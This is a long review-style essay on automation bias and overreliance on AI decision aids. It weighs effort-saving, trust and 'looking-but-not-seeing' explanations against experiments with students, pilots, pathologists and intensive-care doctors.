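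The theory is most useful for explaining slow reactions to sudden failures. Young estimates that people can take up to a minute to become fully engaged in driving again, which is far too long in an emergency. The theory could also help explain why aided students at the simulated radar screen were slower to spot the first pair of aircraft that the aid missed.

The theory that attention shrinks when demand is low is a poor explanation for errors in self-paced decisions. The medical students typically spent minutes on each prescribing case and could have taken longer, which should have given their attention enough time to recover. If the theory were right, they should also have had more attention available for the long, demanding cases, but they followed wrong alerts about as often in those as in the short ones.

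## Can checking cost too much even when there is time to spare?

The medical students who followed false alerts had no deadline and no second task. They still had to open a drug reference, read an entry and work out whether it applied to the patient. Having plenty of time makes that work easier to fit in, but the thinking is just as tiresome. Someone who believes the alerts are nearly always right may decide that it isn't worth the trouble. This is the best defence of effort-saving accounts, and it comes from the cost-benefit version.

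### A rule for when to check

The cost-benefit version becomes clearer as a rule. A person checks the aid's output if

q × d × L > time cost + effort cost

Here q is the chance, as the person sees it, that the aid is wrong, d is the chance that a check would reveal the error, and L is the loss the person avoids by catching it. For the explanation to hold, people only need to behave roughly as if they had done this calculation.

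Suppose an office worker uses an AI assistant to draft replies to customers, each quoting a price. A wrong price costs £10 to put right (L = 10), and checking the draft against the price list catches eight in ten wrong prices (d = 0.8). The worker dislikes the mental effort of a check about as much as losing 20p. The time a check takes is worth another 60p on a busy day and nothing on a quiet one.

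| Believed chance that the draft is wrong | Expected gain from checking | Busy day (a check costs £0.80) | Quiet day (a check costs £0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | £0.96 | Checks | Checks |
| 6% | £0.48 | Doesn't check | Checks |
| 2% | £0.16 | Doesn't check | Doesn't check |

At 6%, the worker checks only on the quiet day, as the overload version also predicts. At 2%, the worker doesn't check on either day. Even on the quiet day, when rested and with nothing else to do, the worker would let a wrong price through to save effort.

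The break-even point is the total cost divided by d × L, or 10% on the busy day and 2.5% on the quiet one. Removing the deadline therefore changes behaviour only for workers whose estimate lies between those two figures. This might be why a deadline made so little difference to how often people followed wrong advice in Shaw and Nave's chatbot puzzles and in the pathology experiment. Most participants may have trusted the aid too much, or too little, for a deadline to matter. But neither experiment measured q in a way that would confirm this.

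The rule leaves out some things, such as the harm done when people check advice that was right and sometimes reject it. If the worker wrongly "corrects" one good price in a hundred, and each mistake costs the same £10, each check loses almost 10p on average. At q = 2%, that removes more than half of the 16p gain.

*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), a formal model of how reliance develops in a population, also includes the option of ignoring the AI and solving the problem alone, and it treats correcting any error found as part of the effort of checking. Correction matters little when errors are rare. The option of working alone matters more, because if a proper check takes as much thought as doing the job, an aid saves effort only for people who don't check it.

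### Trust and effort can look the same

Two workers might both let the drafts through on a quiet day for different reasons. One thinks 2% of the drafts are wrong, which makes a check worth 16p, but would pay 20p to avoid it. The other thinks 6% are wrong, which makes a check worth 48p, but finds checking so tedious that they would pay 60p to avoid it. The first skips the check because they trust the assistant, and the second because they dislike the work.

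Information about the assistant separates the two workers. If both learn that it gets 6% of prices wrong, the first begins to check and the second carries on as before. Higher stakes or easier checks wouldn't separate them, because both would start checking if a wrong price cost £20 instead of £10, or if a check took half the effort.

*Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a 2026 survey of health professionals who use AI to draft clinical documents, shows the same ambiguity. Respondents verified 70% of the drafts on average, although most had seen the tools make clinically relevant errors. Verification was less complete among those who trusted the tools more and more complete among those who had met errors, which points to q. But the survey can't distinguish people who skim passages they have good reason to trust from people who have become complacent, and it didn't measure the effort of reading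 line by line.

### Is thinking costly when nothing else competes for attention?

The defence holds only if people are averse to mental effort even when they have plenty of time. If a rested person with an empty afternoon didn't mind the effort, they would check whenever there was any chance of catching an error. Psychologists have looked for this aversion in experiments that don't involve decision aids, so the evidence doesn't depend on the errors it is meant to explain.

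#### Choosing the easier task

In the demand selection task, which Kool and colleagues introduced in 2010, people repeatedly choose between two patterns, and each choice reveals a coloured digit (*Dispositional cognitive effort investment and behavioral demand avoidance*). If the digit is one colour, they decide whether it is above or below five, and if it is the other, whether it is odd or even. The colour usually stays the same with one pattern and usually changes with the other, so people who choose the second pattern have to keep switching rules. *Is it cognitive effort you measure?* explains that nobody tells participants about this difference or rewards them for choosing either pattern.

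Most people tend to choose the easier of two tasks. In *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, 811 people chose it 65% of the time. The preference was stronger in *Investigating an effort avoidance account of attentional strategy choice*, where people chose between following a colour cue and making a harder judgement about quantities. Of the 50 people, 46 chose the easier task more often, and on average they chose it 87% of the time.

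Avoiding effort isn't the only possible reason for choosing the easier pattern. People in the larger study were slightly more accurate with it (95% against 93%), so some may have been avoiding mistakes. Switching rules also slows people down, so the easier pattern may have saved time. But people with higher IQs avoided the demanding pattern more, which would be odd if people avoided it mainly because they couldn't cope with it.

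#### Paying to avoid effort

In *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013) put a price on mental effort using a task that took the same time at every level of difficulty. Participants watched a series of letters and judged whether each matched the one shown a certain number of places earlier. Comparing a letter with the previous one is easy, but comparing it with the one four places back requires holding four letters in mind and updating them each time a new one appears.

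After practising, participants chose between repeating a harder level for $2 and repeating the easiest level for less. The researchers adjusted the smaller offer after each choice until the two seemed equally attractive. The 25 younger adults gave up an average of $1.02 of the $2 to avoid the four-back level, and the 25 older adults gave up an average of $1.60. Participants later repeated one of the levels they had chosen and were paid for it. Their pay depended on keeping up their effort, not on their score, so they had no financial reason to avoid a level at which they made mistakes. Participants still valued the harder levels less after the researchers allowed for accuracy and speed.

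This is the clearest evidence that people will pay to avoid thinking even when it saves them no time. But participants had 1.5 seconds to respond to each letter, so it isn't quite evidence about unhurried thinking. They reported feeling more rushed at the harder levels, and may have paid partly to escape that feeling. Someone reading a drug reference at their own pace isn't under that time pressure.

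People also differed greatly. Some chose the easy level almost regardless of what they gave up for it, while others always chose the harder one. The average effort cost is therefore a poor guide to any one person's, and for some people the effort cost of this task was too small to detect.

How much effort deters people may also depend on when they have to make it. *Temporal dynamics of effort discounting* reports experiments in which everyone was paid a month later, whenever they did the work. Postponing a demanding task made an offer to do it more attractive, but postponing an easy one didn't. Someone may therefore intend to check an aid's advice but find, when the time comes, that checking is more trouble than it had seemed.

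#### Why an idle mind still has a price

Kurzban and Myers, in *An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance*, attribute the unpleasant feeling of effort to the mind's estimate of the costs and benefits of staying on a task, not to a physical resource running out. Under this model, which researchers also apply to lapses of vigilance, effort has an opportunity cost even when a person has only one task.

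The model also implies that the same check should feel harder with a phone on the desk than in an empty room. Researchers studying automation bias usually count both as single-task conditions.

Brain imaging gives some support for an effort cost, though not specifically for the opportunity-cost model. In an experiment described in *Neural and Behavioral Evidence for an Intrinsic Cost of Self-Control*, McGuire and Botvinick recorded activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in controlling attention and action. The more a task engaged this region, the more people later avoided it. In a related study, greater activity there during a demanding task predicted that the striatum, a region that responds to rewards, would respond less to payment for the task.

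#### Does thinking feel bad?

These experiments mostly infer how much people dislike effort from their choices. *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) used people's ratings of their feelings more directly. It combined 170 studies, covering 358 tasks and 4,670 people, that had all used the same questionnaire to ask about effort and frustration. Tasks rated one point more effortful tended to be rated 0.85 points more frustrating.

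The link was about as strong whether or not people controlled how they did the task, which suggests that it doesn't depend on someone else setting the method. It also held for short and long tasks and for people with and without relevant experience, though it was weaker in studies from Asia. The feeling was usually mild, with frustration averaging about 35 on a 100-point scale.

Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026), in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, object that the effort question measures how difficult a task is, not how intensely people think. A difficult task might frustrate people because they keep failing at it. They add that the studies may not have included thinking that people start for its own sake, which should be enjoyable according to theories of intrinsic motivation. Both objections are good reasons to doubt that all thinking is unpleasant. They weaken the defence of effort-saving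 accounts less, because people rarely check an aid's output for fun, so checking is more like the assigned tasks in the meta-analysis than like chess.

*The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making* took people's skill into account when comparing demand levels, and its results are harder for an effort-saving account to explain. When the two levels were fairly close, people were largely indifferent between them, and some preferred the harder one. Preferences were clearer when the levels were further apart. A little extra thinking may therefore be a negligible burden, at least for people who feel able to do the task. An effort-saving account works only if checking is noticeably more demanding than accepting the advice.

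The evidence makes it very plausible that the effort of demanding mental work is a burden even without time pressure. It doesn't establish how large that burden is when someone looks up one medicine or compares one price.

### Making AI advice easier to check

If effort keeps people from checking, they should make fewer errors when checking is easier. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this in five studies with 731 people recruited online. Participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. The researchers didn't tell participants how accurate it was, and gave them no feedback after the practice rounds.

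Earlier experiments had found that explaining an AI's advice rarely stops people from accepting wrong answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that those explanations took too much work to check. In one experiment, people estimated the calories in a photograph of a meal, and the AI explained its estimate by listing the calories in each ingredient. Checking that list takes about as much thought as making a fresh estimate. Checking a highlighted route through a large maze takes much less work than finding one, because people only have to follow the line and see whether it passes through a wall.

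| What the researchers changed | Effect on how often people accepted a wrong exit |
|---|---|
| A medium maze instead of a small one, with no explanation | Increased |
| Highlighting the AI's route | No clear effect in small or medium mazes, but a decrease in large ones |
| Describing the route in words ("left, up, right") instead of highlighting it | Increased in medium and large mazes |
| Turning the highlighted route blue after it crossed a wall | Fell to zero |
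| Raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents | Decreased |

The written directions contained the same information as the highlighted route, but people had to trace each step themselves, and the directions were no better than no explanation. This is relevant to language models, whose explanations are usually paragraphs of text and may take longer to check than the answer took to read.

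The bonus result supports the other side of the rule, since a larger reward increases L. It also counts against the strict miser version, under which higher stakes should make little difference. Highlighting had more than twice the effect of the bonus in the researchers' statistical model (2.47 against 0.93), so at least in this task, making a check easier helped more than making it fifty times as profitable. The bonus result may not generalize, though, because people in the *Raising the Stakes* experiment tended to defer to a wrong AI more often when more depended on the decision.

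#### What the mazes leave open

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people choose strategically how much to rely on an AI. Their results fit that conclusion well, but they don't isolate mental effort.

A highlighted route saves time as well as effort. Participants had no deadline, but in most of the studies they got $4 for about 20 minutes' work, so someone who finished sooner earned more per hour.

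Highlighting also raises d, the chance that a check succeeds, because without it someone may search a large maze carefully and still choose the wrong exit. So highlighting changes more than effort, and this is most true of the route that turned blue. The blue line appeared only when the AI was wrong, so after a practice round it amounted to an error message. It changed what people knew about that answer as well as how much work it took to check it.

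The figure of zero is also less certain than it may seem, because only 15 people saw the blue routes, and each received about three wrong suggestions in the main part of the study. If one person in six were prone to accept them anyway, a group of 15 would include no such person about 6% of the time.

The researchers tried to measure the value of easier checks directly, using a version of Westbrook and colleagues' method. Participants chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation for fewer. They gave up about 19 credits more for highlighted routes than for written ones, worth roughly two cents. But they earned credits only for correct answers. If an explanation raises someone's chance of being right from 70% to 90%, giving up as many as 22 credits would be worthwhile even for a person who doesn't mind effort. The choice therefore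 reflects how useful people found the explanations, and saved effort may be only part of that usefulness.

The maze experiments also didn't measure checking itself. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts experiments by whether they studied doubt about an AI's answer, attempts to verify it or reliance on it. It classes a maze experiment of this kind under reliance alone, because the outcome was whether people accepted a wrong suggestion. People who looked for the error and missed it would score the same as people who never looked.

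#### When the pattern breaks down

In the second experiment of *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants steered a simulated ship away from collisions with the help of an aid that was right about seven times in eight. They followed its advice less often on harder problems. The researchers had predicted the opposite, and harder problems should encourage people to accept advice, since they take more work to check independently. The researchers attribute the result to the aid's lower reliability on those problems, which reduced people's trust in it.

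The rule can fit both results. A harder problem makes checking take more effort and may also raise q, and these have opposite effects on whether people check. In the mazes, the AI was equally accurate at every size and participants got no feedback during the test, so they had little reason to revise q. This explanation is reasonable, but it came only after the results were known.

*Leaving money on the table* reports a result that is harder to explain by effort-saving. In a detection task, 127 people used a diagnostic aid less than they should have, and they fell furthest short of optimal use when the aid was most reliable or the task was hardest. Those are the conditions in which relying on the aid would have saved the most work for the least risk. People were giving up accuracy and doing more of the thinking themselves. Some may have overrated their own judgement, but if so, their confidence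 influenced them more than the wish to save effort.

Laboratory results about effort may also be a poor guide to skilled work. *Cost–benefit considerations have limited effect on the decision to exert cognitive effort* studied people choosing between strategies for real programming tasks and found that costs and benefits explained less of their choices than laboratory work had suggested. Habit and familiarity could easily matter more to a programmer than the number of mental steps a strategy requires.

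People do seem to ration their thinking in other everyday choices. *Reducing cognitive demand fails to mitigate choice overload* recorded brain activity and eye movements while people picked a film. It found that they made little effort when all the options were attractive, and more when the options were worse and finding a good one mattered more. This fits the rule, and the evidence doesn't rely only on people's reports of how hard they tried.

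#### Tools within reach

Chatbot users often have a way to check an answer close at hand. Participants in *The Decision to Verify* (2026) searched for information with a chatbot and had fact-checking tools available, and 87% used a tool at least once. Some who trusted chatbots still accepted answers without checking, and others asked the same chatbot to confirm what it had just told them. That check takes almost no effort but is unlikely to reveal much, so in the rule both its effort and its d are very low.

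People also agreed more often with a warm-mannered chatbot, specifically when its information was wrong. The paper's interpretation is that they trusted the AI instead of making the effort to verify further. But a friendly tone doesn't make a fact-checking tool harder to use. If the tone changed how people weighed the check, it probably did so by lowering q, so this result supports a trust explanation better than an effort-saving one.

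### Could any result count against the rule?

The main objection to the rule is that a defender can always blame an unchecked error on the effort of checking. If checking always takes some effort, researchers can't remove that effort to test whether the errors go away.

A defender of the effort-saving explanation can adjust other quantities besides effort. In the easiest prescribing cases, 69% of students followed a false alert, although the entry that contradicted it was easy to reach. Perhaps reading the entry was tedious. The students may also have believed that the alerts were almost always right, doubted that they would understand the entry, or cared little about fictional patients. Any of these would explain why checking didn't seem worth the effort. But because nobody measured them before looking at the errors, they could explain a figure of 30% or 90% equally well.

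One reply is that researchers can measure effort separately. In *The economics of cognitive effort*, Westbrook and Braver (2013) warned that some predictions of the opportunity-cost model may be untestable without methods from behavioural economics. They proposed studying effort in the same way as other costs, such as risk and delay. For example, researchers can measure how much people will pay to avoid a task. With such a measure, defenders of the theory can't always assume an effort cost to explain a result. Some of the people whom Westbrook and colleagues tested always chose the hardest level on offer, so the measured cost can be close to zero.

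How much a person dislikes one kind of thinking may not predict how much they dislike another. David and colleagues note that different tasks for measuring effort-based choices correlate only weakly with one another, so a person's dislike of remembering letters is a poor guide to their dislike of reading about drug interactions. Researchers would have to measure how much people dislike the check itself, without letting better accuracy or a shorter session add to the check's value, which the maze studies didn't manage.

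A fair test would then fix the other quantities too. In the pricing example, researchers would first establish that people value the effort of a check at about 20p. They would tell participants that 6% of the drafts are wrong, confirm that they believe it, and fine them £10 for each error they let through. A trial run would show that a check finds eight errors in ten. With no deadline and no reward for finishing early, participants should check, because each check would save them an average of 48p in fines, more than twice the value of the effort. If most of them didn't, the cost-benefit version would be wrong about that task, and unmeasured effort could not explain the result.

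The other reply is to predict that errors should become rare as the effort of checking approaches zero, provided that people see some chance of error and care about the result. This prediction doesn't require an exact measure of effort. The evidence for it is mixed. People caught nearly every failure when watching gauges was their only task, and nobody accepted a wrong exit marked by a blue line. But most of the prescribing students followed false alerts that they could have looked up, and chatbot users with fact-checking tools still missed some wrong answers.

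A defender of the effort-saving explanation can point out that the drug reference and the fact-checking tools were easy to open but took more reasoning to use than a gauge. This distinction is fair, and it need not be ad hoc, because researchers can estimate how complex verification is before they run an experiment. But it narrows the prediction considerably, to cases where the whole check, including the reasoning, takes almost no effort. Few important decisions can be checked that easily.

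The reply answers the charge that the cost-benefit version is untestable in principle. Researchers can put a value on effort, measure beliefs about the aid and predict who should check, and the maze experiments show that acceptance of wrong advice does change with the difficulty of checking and with the reward. The reply is a much weaker defence of the claim that effort explains the errors of rested people with time to spare. The rule fits the prescribing experiment with values chosen after the event, and a low q fits just as well as high effort. Even a good measure of effort would explain only the decision to check. Nearly half of the students who opened the entry contradicting a false alert still followed the alert, although they had already made at least some of the effort to check.

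## Why do some people check everything and still follow the wrong advice?

The prescribing logs record which drug entries the medical students opened but not what the students understood from them, so we can't tell from the logs why so many opened the entry contradicting a false alert and still followed the alert. In two experiments with a simulated life-support system, researchers came closer to an explanation by measuring how long people spent on the evidence and asking them what they had seen.

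### Opening every reading and missing the error

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) used the same simulation as the sleep-loss study, in which students supervised the system and dealt with its faults. In the first experiment, 42 engineering students had an aid that diagnosed each fault, and 14 worked without one. All of them had completed a training session of four and a half hours and passed a test. The researchers again warned the aided students to check every diagnosis.

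To check a diagnosis, students usually had to open two to four readings on gauges and graphs. For the hardest faults, they also had to adjust the system and watch how it responded. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong.

Eighteen of the 42 aided students followed the wrong diagnosis. The aid came in three versions that took over different amounts of the repair work, and the error rate ranged from 36% to 50% across them. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. The fault was therefore well within the students' ability, and the wrong advice caused most of the errors.

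Seven of the 18 had not opened all the readings they needed. The other 11 had, and those readings clearly contradicted the aid.

Manzey and colleagues found that students who followed the wrong diagnosis spent less time on each reading than those who rejected it, but found no such difference while the aid was right. The students who caught the error slowed down when the readings didn't fit the diagnosis, while the others kept to their usual pace. It is hard to tell cause from effect here, because a longer look may help someone notice a contradiction, but noticing one also gives them a reason to look longer.

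The students also had two small side tasks, and the faulty system could drift out of its safe range while they worked. So the experiment is better evidence of how these errors happen than of whether they persist without pressure.

### Asking people what they saw

Someone can open a contrary reading and still follow the advice for several reasons. Suppose the aid names a fault that would leave the nitrogen flow normal, but the gauge shows that the flow is far too low. What the student can report immediately afterwards depends on what went wrong:

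| What goes wrong | What the student does with the reading | What the student could report |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow reading | Looks at the gauge without taking in the value | Nothing definite, or a guess |
| Reinterpretation | Sees the normal flow they expect, or explains the low flow away | A normal flow, or a low one with an innocent explanation |
| Anchoring | Starts from the aid's diagnosis and gives the reading too little weight | A low flow that doesn't seem quite enough to reject the diagnosis |
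| Discounting | Recognises the conflict but believes the aid | A low flow that contradicts the diagnosis |

In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each of 88 students had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis. They then asked which readings the student had opened and what these had shown.

Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis. Six had not opened everything they needed. Of the five who had, four couldn't correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four remembered the nitrogen flow as normal, although it had been much lower, and the fourth couldn't recall how two of the readings compared. Only one of the eleven knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he gave no clear reason for following it. Among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, four couldn't recall everything they had checked.

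Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing" and compare it to inattentional blindness, in which people miss something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes a study in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules and about 83% missed a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. The comparison is imperfect because the radiologists had no reason to look for a gorilla, whereas the students had opened the flow reading to find out what the flow was.

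The three students who remembered a normal flow reported the value that the aid's diagnosis implied. Reinterpretation explains this at least as well as shallow reading does. The students may have seen what they expected, or they may have taken in nothing and filled in a value when the researchers asked. Three people are too few to decide between these explanations, but the experiment does suggest that discounting was rare.

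Seeing the aid fail had a large effect. Half of the students had seen it make a mistake at the start of the session, and only 2 of those 44 followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the other 44. The number of correct diagnoses before the final mistake mattered less. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, 6 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and 3 of 22 did after twenty. If people read less carefully the longer an aid is correct, there should have been more errors after twenty correct diagnoses than after five.

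People can also make these errors because they check incompletely, which may be more common than looking without seeing. Most of the errors in earlier experiments by Bahner and colleagues, which used essentially the same task, seem to have followed incomplete checks. The same seems true of the errors in the sleep-loss study.

### Putting the computer and the gauges side by side

Skitka's NASA report describes three studies that tested whether people who follow wrong advice fail to look at other information or see it and discount it. The studies used written scenarios that gave people both the computer's reading and the gauge's, so they didn't have to look for contrary information. If people discount gauges in favour of computers, they should still prefer the computer in these scenarios, but if they just don't look, the preference should disappear.

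In one study, 70 students imagined being pilots who hear a bang and smell smoke. The computer indicates that engine 1 is on fire, but the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. The students first had to identify what each source recommended. They then made 18 choices about which engine to shut down, as the researchers varied the distance to the nearest airport and the stated reliability of each source. (The reliabilities were 50%, 80% and a top level that the report gives as 90% in some places and 99% in others.)

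Skitka scored each choice as +1 for following the computer and −1 for following the gauges. The average was 0.01, so the students as a group had no preference for the computer. They generally followed whichever source was more reliable, and when the two were equally reliable they split about evenly. Skitka concluded that people in the flight simulator had stopped their analysis before reaching the gauges, rather than seeing the gauges and discounting them.

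The other two studies also found no overall preference for the computer. In one, 69 students imagined driving a new car at night when either the computer or the gauges indicated that the engine was overheating and the other showed nothing wrong. Their average preference was −0.01. In the other, 61 students imagined supervising a nuclear reactor with a similar conflict, and their average was 0.04.

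However, these students tended to follow whichever source recommended taking action. In the reactor study, the average was 0.36 when the computer called for an emergency shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did. The preference depended on the risks. It was stronger when leaving the reactor running might release radiation, and it disappeared in the car study when stopping meant pulling over in an unsafe part of town.

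A preference for action could also explain some commission errors in the flight simulator, where the panel prompted students to do something while the gauges generally indicated doing nothing or something different. That preference can't explain the errors in the life-support experiments, because the alarm was real and students had to order a repair whichever diagnosis they accepted.

#### What the scenarios leave open

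The scenarios gave students the contrary information and made the conflict obvious. Students didn't have to read a gauge, remember its normal value or work out what the reading implied. The scenarios would therefore have prevented errors caused by shallow reading or reinterpretation, as well as those caused by failing to look. The results are evidence against a general tendency to discount gauges once people recognise a conflict, but they don't show that people who make commission errors never looked.

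The averages also hide differences between people. In the airplane study, individual scores clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, where +0.33 means that a student followed the computer in 12 of the 18 choices. Students who leaned towards the computer and students who leaned towards the gauges cancelled each other out in the average. They wouldn't cancel out in a task where only the aid is wrong, because those who favour the gauges would get the answer right. A minority who discount contrary evidence could therefore still make many errors.

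Discounting evidence against the aid can also be reasonable, because a person may misread that evidence. Suppose an aid misdiagnoses 20 faults in 1,000. A person who checks every diagnosis finds 18 of those errors, but also sees apparent contradictions in 49 of the 980 correct diagnoses. The aid is wrong in only 18 of the 67 cases where the evidence seems to contradict it, or about 27%. For this person, a contradiction is a reason to look again, but not proof that the aid is wrong.

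The students in the life-support experiment had some reason for such self-doubt. Students without an aid diagnosed about 91% of faults correctly, whereas the aid had been right every time. Aviation Today suggests that pilots who follow a computer may doubt themselves more than they trust the machine. But students who noticed the conflict and suspected they had misread something should have looked longer, and those who followed the wrong diagnosis generally didn't.

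### Remembering signs that were never there

In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Burdick, pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits received a false message that an engine was on fire. Afterwards, they tended to remember confirming signs that would have justified following the message, although those signs had not been there.

Aviation Today reports that the researchers reminded the pilots before the flight of five other indicators of an engine fire, yet virtually all the pilots shut an engine down. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer. So they knew the right rule, and may have thought they were following it if they believed the other signs had been present.

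In *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, Mosier (2009) calls these recollections phantom memories and attributes them to "false coherence", a tendency to see what one expects instead of what is there. She suggests that experience can make this worse. An experienced pilot knows that a real fire produces several signs together, so the message may bring all of them to mind and make a missing one easy to overlook.

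But the pilots described their evidence after they had acted. They may have assumed that the other signs were present, or they may have added them to their accounts later to make sense of the shutdown. Some may never have looked at the other indicators. Although the second life-support experiment rests on only five students, it is more informative because computer logs confirmed that they had opened the readings, and they were questioned immediately after the decision.

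### Wrong advice compared with no advice

People might also do badly when an aid fails because they have got out of the habit of diagnosing faults themselves. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, separated this effect from the influence of wrong advice. Participants ran a process-control simulation with an aid that was right for several trials. The aid then gave one group a wrong diagnosis and another group no diagnosis. A control group never had an aid.

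People whose aid disappeared took longer and were somewhat less accurate, but accuracy fell much more among people who received a wrong diagnosis. If loss of practice or a general lapse of attention were the whole problem, both groups should have done about equally badly, so the wrong diagnosis itself must have done additional harm.

Comparing an aid that gives no diagnosis with one that gives a wrong diagnosis doesn't show how the wrong diagnosis misled people. Without a diagnosis to accept, people must work one out themselves. Given a wrong one, they may accept it without checking, look at the other information without processing it, or notice the contradiction and dismiss it. Effort-saving and expectation-based accounts both predict the difference between the two conditions.

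People who used the working aid also reported a lower workload, as the aided students did in the first 2012 experiment. These ratings are better evidence that aids save effort than the flight simulation ratings, which showed no difference in workload.

### Does it help to judge first?

Anchoring is the tendency for a person's estimate to stay close to a number they have already seen. One explanation is that people start from the number and adjust it until they reach a value that seems plausible. Suppose a pathologist estimating the percentage of tumour cells in an image would accept anything between 20% and 45%. If an AI suggests 60%, the pathologist may adjust downwards and stop at 45%, without considering whether 30% would be better.

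In the pathology experiment, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the experts' final estimates, even after accounting for each expert's own unaided estimate. An AI estimate ten percentage points higher was associated with a final estimate about 4.4 points higher. This influence appeared both when it made the expert more accurate and when it made the expert less accurate. Shallow reading of the image can't easily explain it, because the experts' own earlier estimates had slightly more weight than the AI's, so the experts evidently took in the image and compromised between the two estimates.

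Anchoring may also have affected the radiologists who scored mammograms for Dratsch and colleagues, since they too were choosing a point on a scale. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the supposed AI credible, and that 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Even moderately experienced readers' accuracy fell from 81.3% when the suggestion was right to 24.8% when it was wrong. But these figures don't show whether the readers moved part of the way towards the suggestion or copied it.

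An anchor should have more influence if people see it before the evidence. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) tested this with ordinary estimates, not AI advice. The paper divided the distance between each estimate and the anchor by the distance between the true value and the anchor, so a lower figure means stronger anchoring. The average was 0.51 when the anchor came before the background information and 0.68 when it came afterwards.

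*First Impressions* (2026) found a similar effect with AI summaries of user reviews. The summaries influenced people's ratings more when people read them before the reviews, while the reviews had the same influence in either order. Both results give some reason to let people judge before they see an AI's advice. But neither experiment tested whether judging first stops people from following advice they could have shown to be wrong.

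A first judgement may protect people only if they are confident in it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 cases in which a person's first answer to an abstract visual puzzle differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 0.58, which would lower a 50% chance of switching to about 37%. The analysis covered only 27 people, and the researchers hadn't planned it in advance, but it suggests that people weigh the advice against their own answer.

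Judging first could also give people a new reason not to check. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants chose an answer before seeing an AI's suggestion and explanation. One explanation contained a hidden attention test, and 87% of those who saw it failed. The AI had agreed with all of them, so they had little reason to read on. According to the paper, the test was too well hidden, so the figure is a poor measure of carelessness. Still, people who treat agreement as confirmation won't catch errors they share with the AI.

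### Following the eyes of doctors

Eye tracking shows where people look after they see advice, but not what they understand. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a researcher playing a nurse. The doctors had no time pressure. For each of six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, they chose doses of two treatments and then saw a supposed AI's recommendation. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe.

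The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting cases where they asked for a senior opinion. They also stopped 29% of the safe ones. The 19 doctors with usable eye-tracking data fixated on unsafe recommendations 37% more often than on safe ones, but they didn't look at the patient's monitor or chart any more after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one.

Festor and colleagues suggest that the doctors didn't go back to the clinical information to find out why the AI might be wrong. They may not have needed to, because they had already examined the patient and the unsafe doses were extreme. So when people have already made their own judgement, not looking again is weak evidence that they didn't check the advice. No group saw the AI's advice before assessing the patient, so the study can't show how much the first judgement helped.

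The changes in dose are less reassuring, because someone can reject advice outright and still let it influence the dose they choose. The share of the gap between their own dose and the AI's that doctors closed didn't differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. If those shares were similar, the unsafe recommendations may have shifted doses further, because they were more extreme.

Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, tested whether an AI could encourage people to look back at the evidence. Fifty-six medical students and doctors judged whether 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. The AI was wrong about six of them. Half the participants could open a card with instructions on which part of the image to examine and what to look for.

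When the AI was wrong, participants who had the card available switched more often between the AI's answer and the X-ray, and looked at the X-ray for longer. This suggests that people look more when they know where to look. But looking longer is a sign of checking, not proof of it. In the first life-support experiment, students who followed the wrong diagnosis had also looked at most of the evidence, and many had looked at all of it.

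### Is the thinking what costs too much?

A defender of effort-saving accounts can reply that opening a reading takes less effort than thinking it through. To do the latter, the student has to remember what the diagnosis implies, hold the reading in mind and compare the two. A student could open every reading and skip the comparison, and a computer log would record a complete check. On this view, the eleven students who opened everything and followed the wrong diagnosis were still saving effort.

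Other results from the first 2012 experiment show that students did save effort on checking. They opened 97.6% of the necessary readings for the simplest diagnoses, but completed only 91.1% of the necessary steps for the most complex ones. In the complex cases, students with the most automated aid tended to open the readings but skip the necessary system adjustments. Effort saving also fits the written scenarios, where the comparison took almost no work and the preference for the computer disappeared. It could explain the prescribing students too, since reading a drug entry is easier than working out whether it applies to a patient.

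The timing results are harder to reconcile with the reply. While the aid was right, students who would later miss its error spent as long on each reading as those who would catch it. If they had been thinking less all along, they might have moved on faster, though time is only a rough measure of thought and a difference could have gone undetected. But the visible difference appeared when the evidence stopped fitting, which suggests that some students noticed a reason to think harder and others did not. Mosier describes a 2007 study in which pilots generally took longer and double-checked more when information conflicted. Any students who didn't notice the contradiction couldn't have decided that it was too much trouble to resolve.

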